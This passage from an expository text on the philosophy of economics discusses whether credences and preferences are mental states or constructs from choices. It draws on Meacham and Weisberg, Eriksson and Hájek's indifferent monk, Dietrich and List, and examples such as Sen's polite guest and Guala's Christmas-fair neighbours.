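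Guala makes preferences depend on beliefs, so he can't construct beliefs from preferences, but he treats a utility function as only an index of preferences. Dietrich and List give credences and preferences between outcomes the same status, because both are needed to explain Franz's trip to the café. They don't claim that every feature of the numbers, such as one utility being twice another, is real.

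Whether credences summarise preferences or help produce them matters when two accounts fit the same preferences. For example, Dora's bets on the weather fit different credences in rain if money can be worth more to her in one kind of weather than in another. If her credences only summarise her preferences, both accounts are correct and we can use whichever is more convenient. But if they help produce her preferences, at most one account is true, even if we could never tell which from her bets.

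Meacham and Weisberg used their story about Holmes to show that a representation theorem needs a further assumption to connect its numbers with people's minds. They argue that this assumption faces a dilemma. If it is an empirical claim, it is unjustified. If actual people met the theorem's conditions and the numbers described their beliefs and desires, everyone would maximise expected utility, but people seem to fail at this all the time, for example when they give in to temptation.

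If the assumption isn't empirical, they argue, the resulting view is uninteresting. We could define "credence" as a number we calculate from preferences. But then we couldn't assume that a credence has anything to do with how confident someone is, which is what we wanted to know.

Meacham and Weisberg prefer a more modest approach, in which theorists start from the everyday notions of confidence and desire and rely on psychologists to find out how these states work and whether the notions are sound. In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek proposed another alternative, treating degree of belief as a primitive notion that we don't define through preferences or anything else. They imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't prefer any bet to any other, but he may still think rain is more likely than snow.

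Savage's theorem doesn't apply to the monk, because it requires the agent to prefer some things to others and he is indifferent between everything. Like Holmes, he is a problem for defining credences through preferences, but not for measuring the credences of people who do care what happens. Someone who takes credence as primitive still needs a way to measure it, and may end up using bets.

### What counts as evidence?

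A view about what preferences are doesn't settle what evidence economists should use. Dietrich and List point out that a mentalist, who takes preferences to be mental states, can still rely on choices alone as evidence, perhaps to keep economics distinct from psychology. The phrase "revealed preference" even suggests that choices are evidence of preferences rather than the preferences themselves. Still, mentalists have more reason than behaviourists to use other evidence as well.

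In the simplest cases this makes little practical difference. If someone's choices between drinks fit exactly one ranking, a behaviourist and a mentalist will both write down that ranking. They are more likely to disagree when several explanations fit. Dietrich and List use a version of Sen's polite guest, who takes the medium apple when offered three and the small one when offered two. He may care which apples he leaves for others, be following a rule of manners, or want his host to think well of him. All three explanations fit both choices, but they imply different things about what is going on in his mind, so his honest answer about why he chose as he did would depend on which one is true.

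A behaviourist could ask him too, and treat the answer as a clue to what he would do in other situations, such as when nobody is watching. We then need to explain why his answer should be a good clue. A mentalist can say that the same state of mind leads him both to take the apple and to give that reason for it.

Beck makes a similar point with an example from Guala. Tony and Vince both give nothing towards a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will give, and regrets that there won't be a fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give whatever the others did. An organiser who noticed Tony's regret could guess that he would contribute if he heard that his neighbours had, and that telling Vince would be a waste of time. Beck argues that a behaviourist can't easily explain why regret is relevant. A behaviourist might have noticed that people who express regret often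 give later. That pattern would be enough to predict what Tony will do, but it wouldn't explain why regret and giving go together.

Brain data can also help to choose between explanations, but Dietrich and List reject the more radical proposal to replace preferences and beliefs with descriptions of the brain. Suppose a cat comes into the kitchen when its owner is preparing food. We can explain this by saying it wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If it then smells food in the living room, we can predict it will go there instead. An explanation that followed every nerve signal from its nose to its legs would be far too complicated, and we would have to work it out again for the living room. Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer have a good argument against reducing economics to neuroscience but have mistaken it for an argument against mentioning minds.

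Verbal reports also have a weakness. Thoma cites evidence that when researchers ask people for their preferences about anything but very simple outcomes, people typically construct an answer on the spot. A question about a detailed option may therefore create the preference it was meant to discover. Asking Thoma whether she likes the taste of coffee is less likely to do this than asking her to rank coffee and tea on a morning when she has a meeting, is running late and has only one tea bag left.
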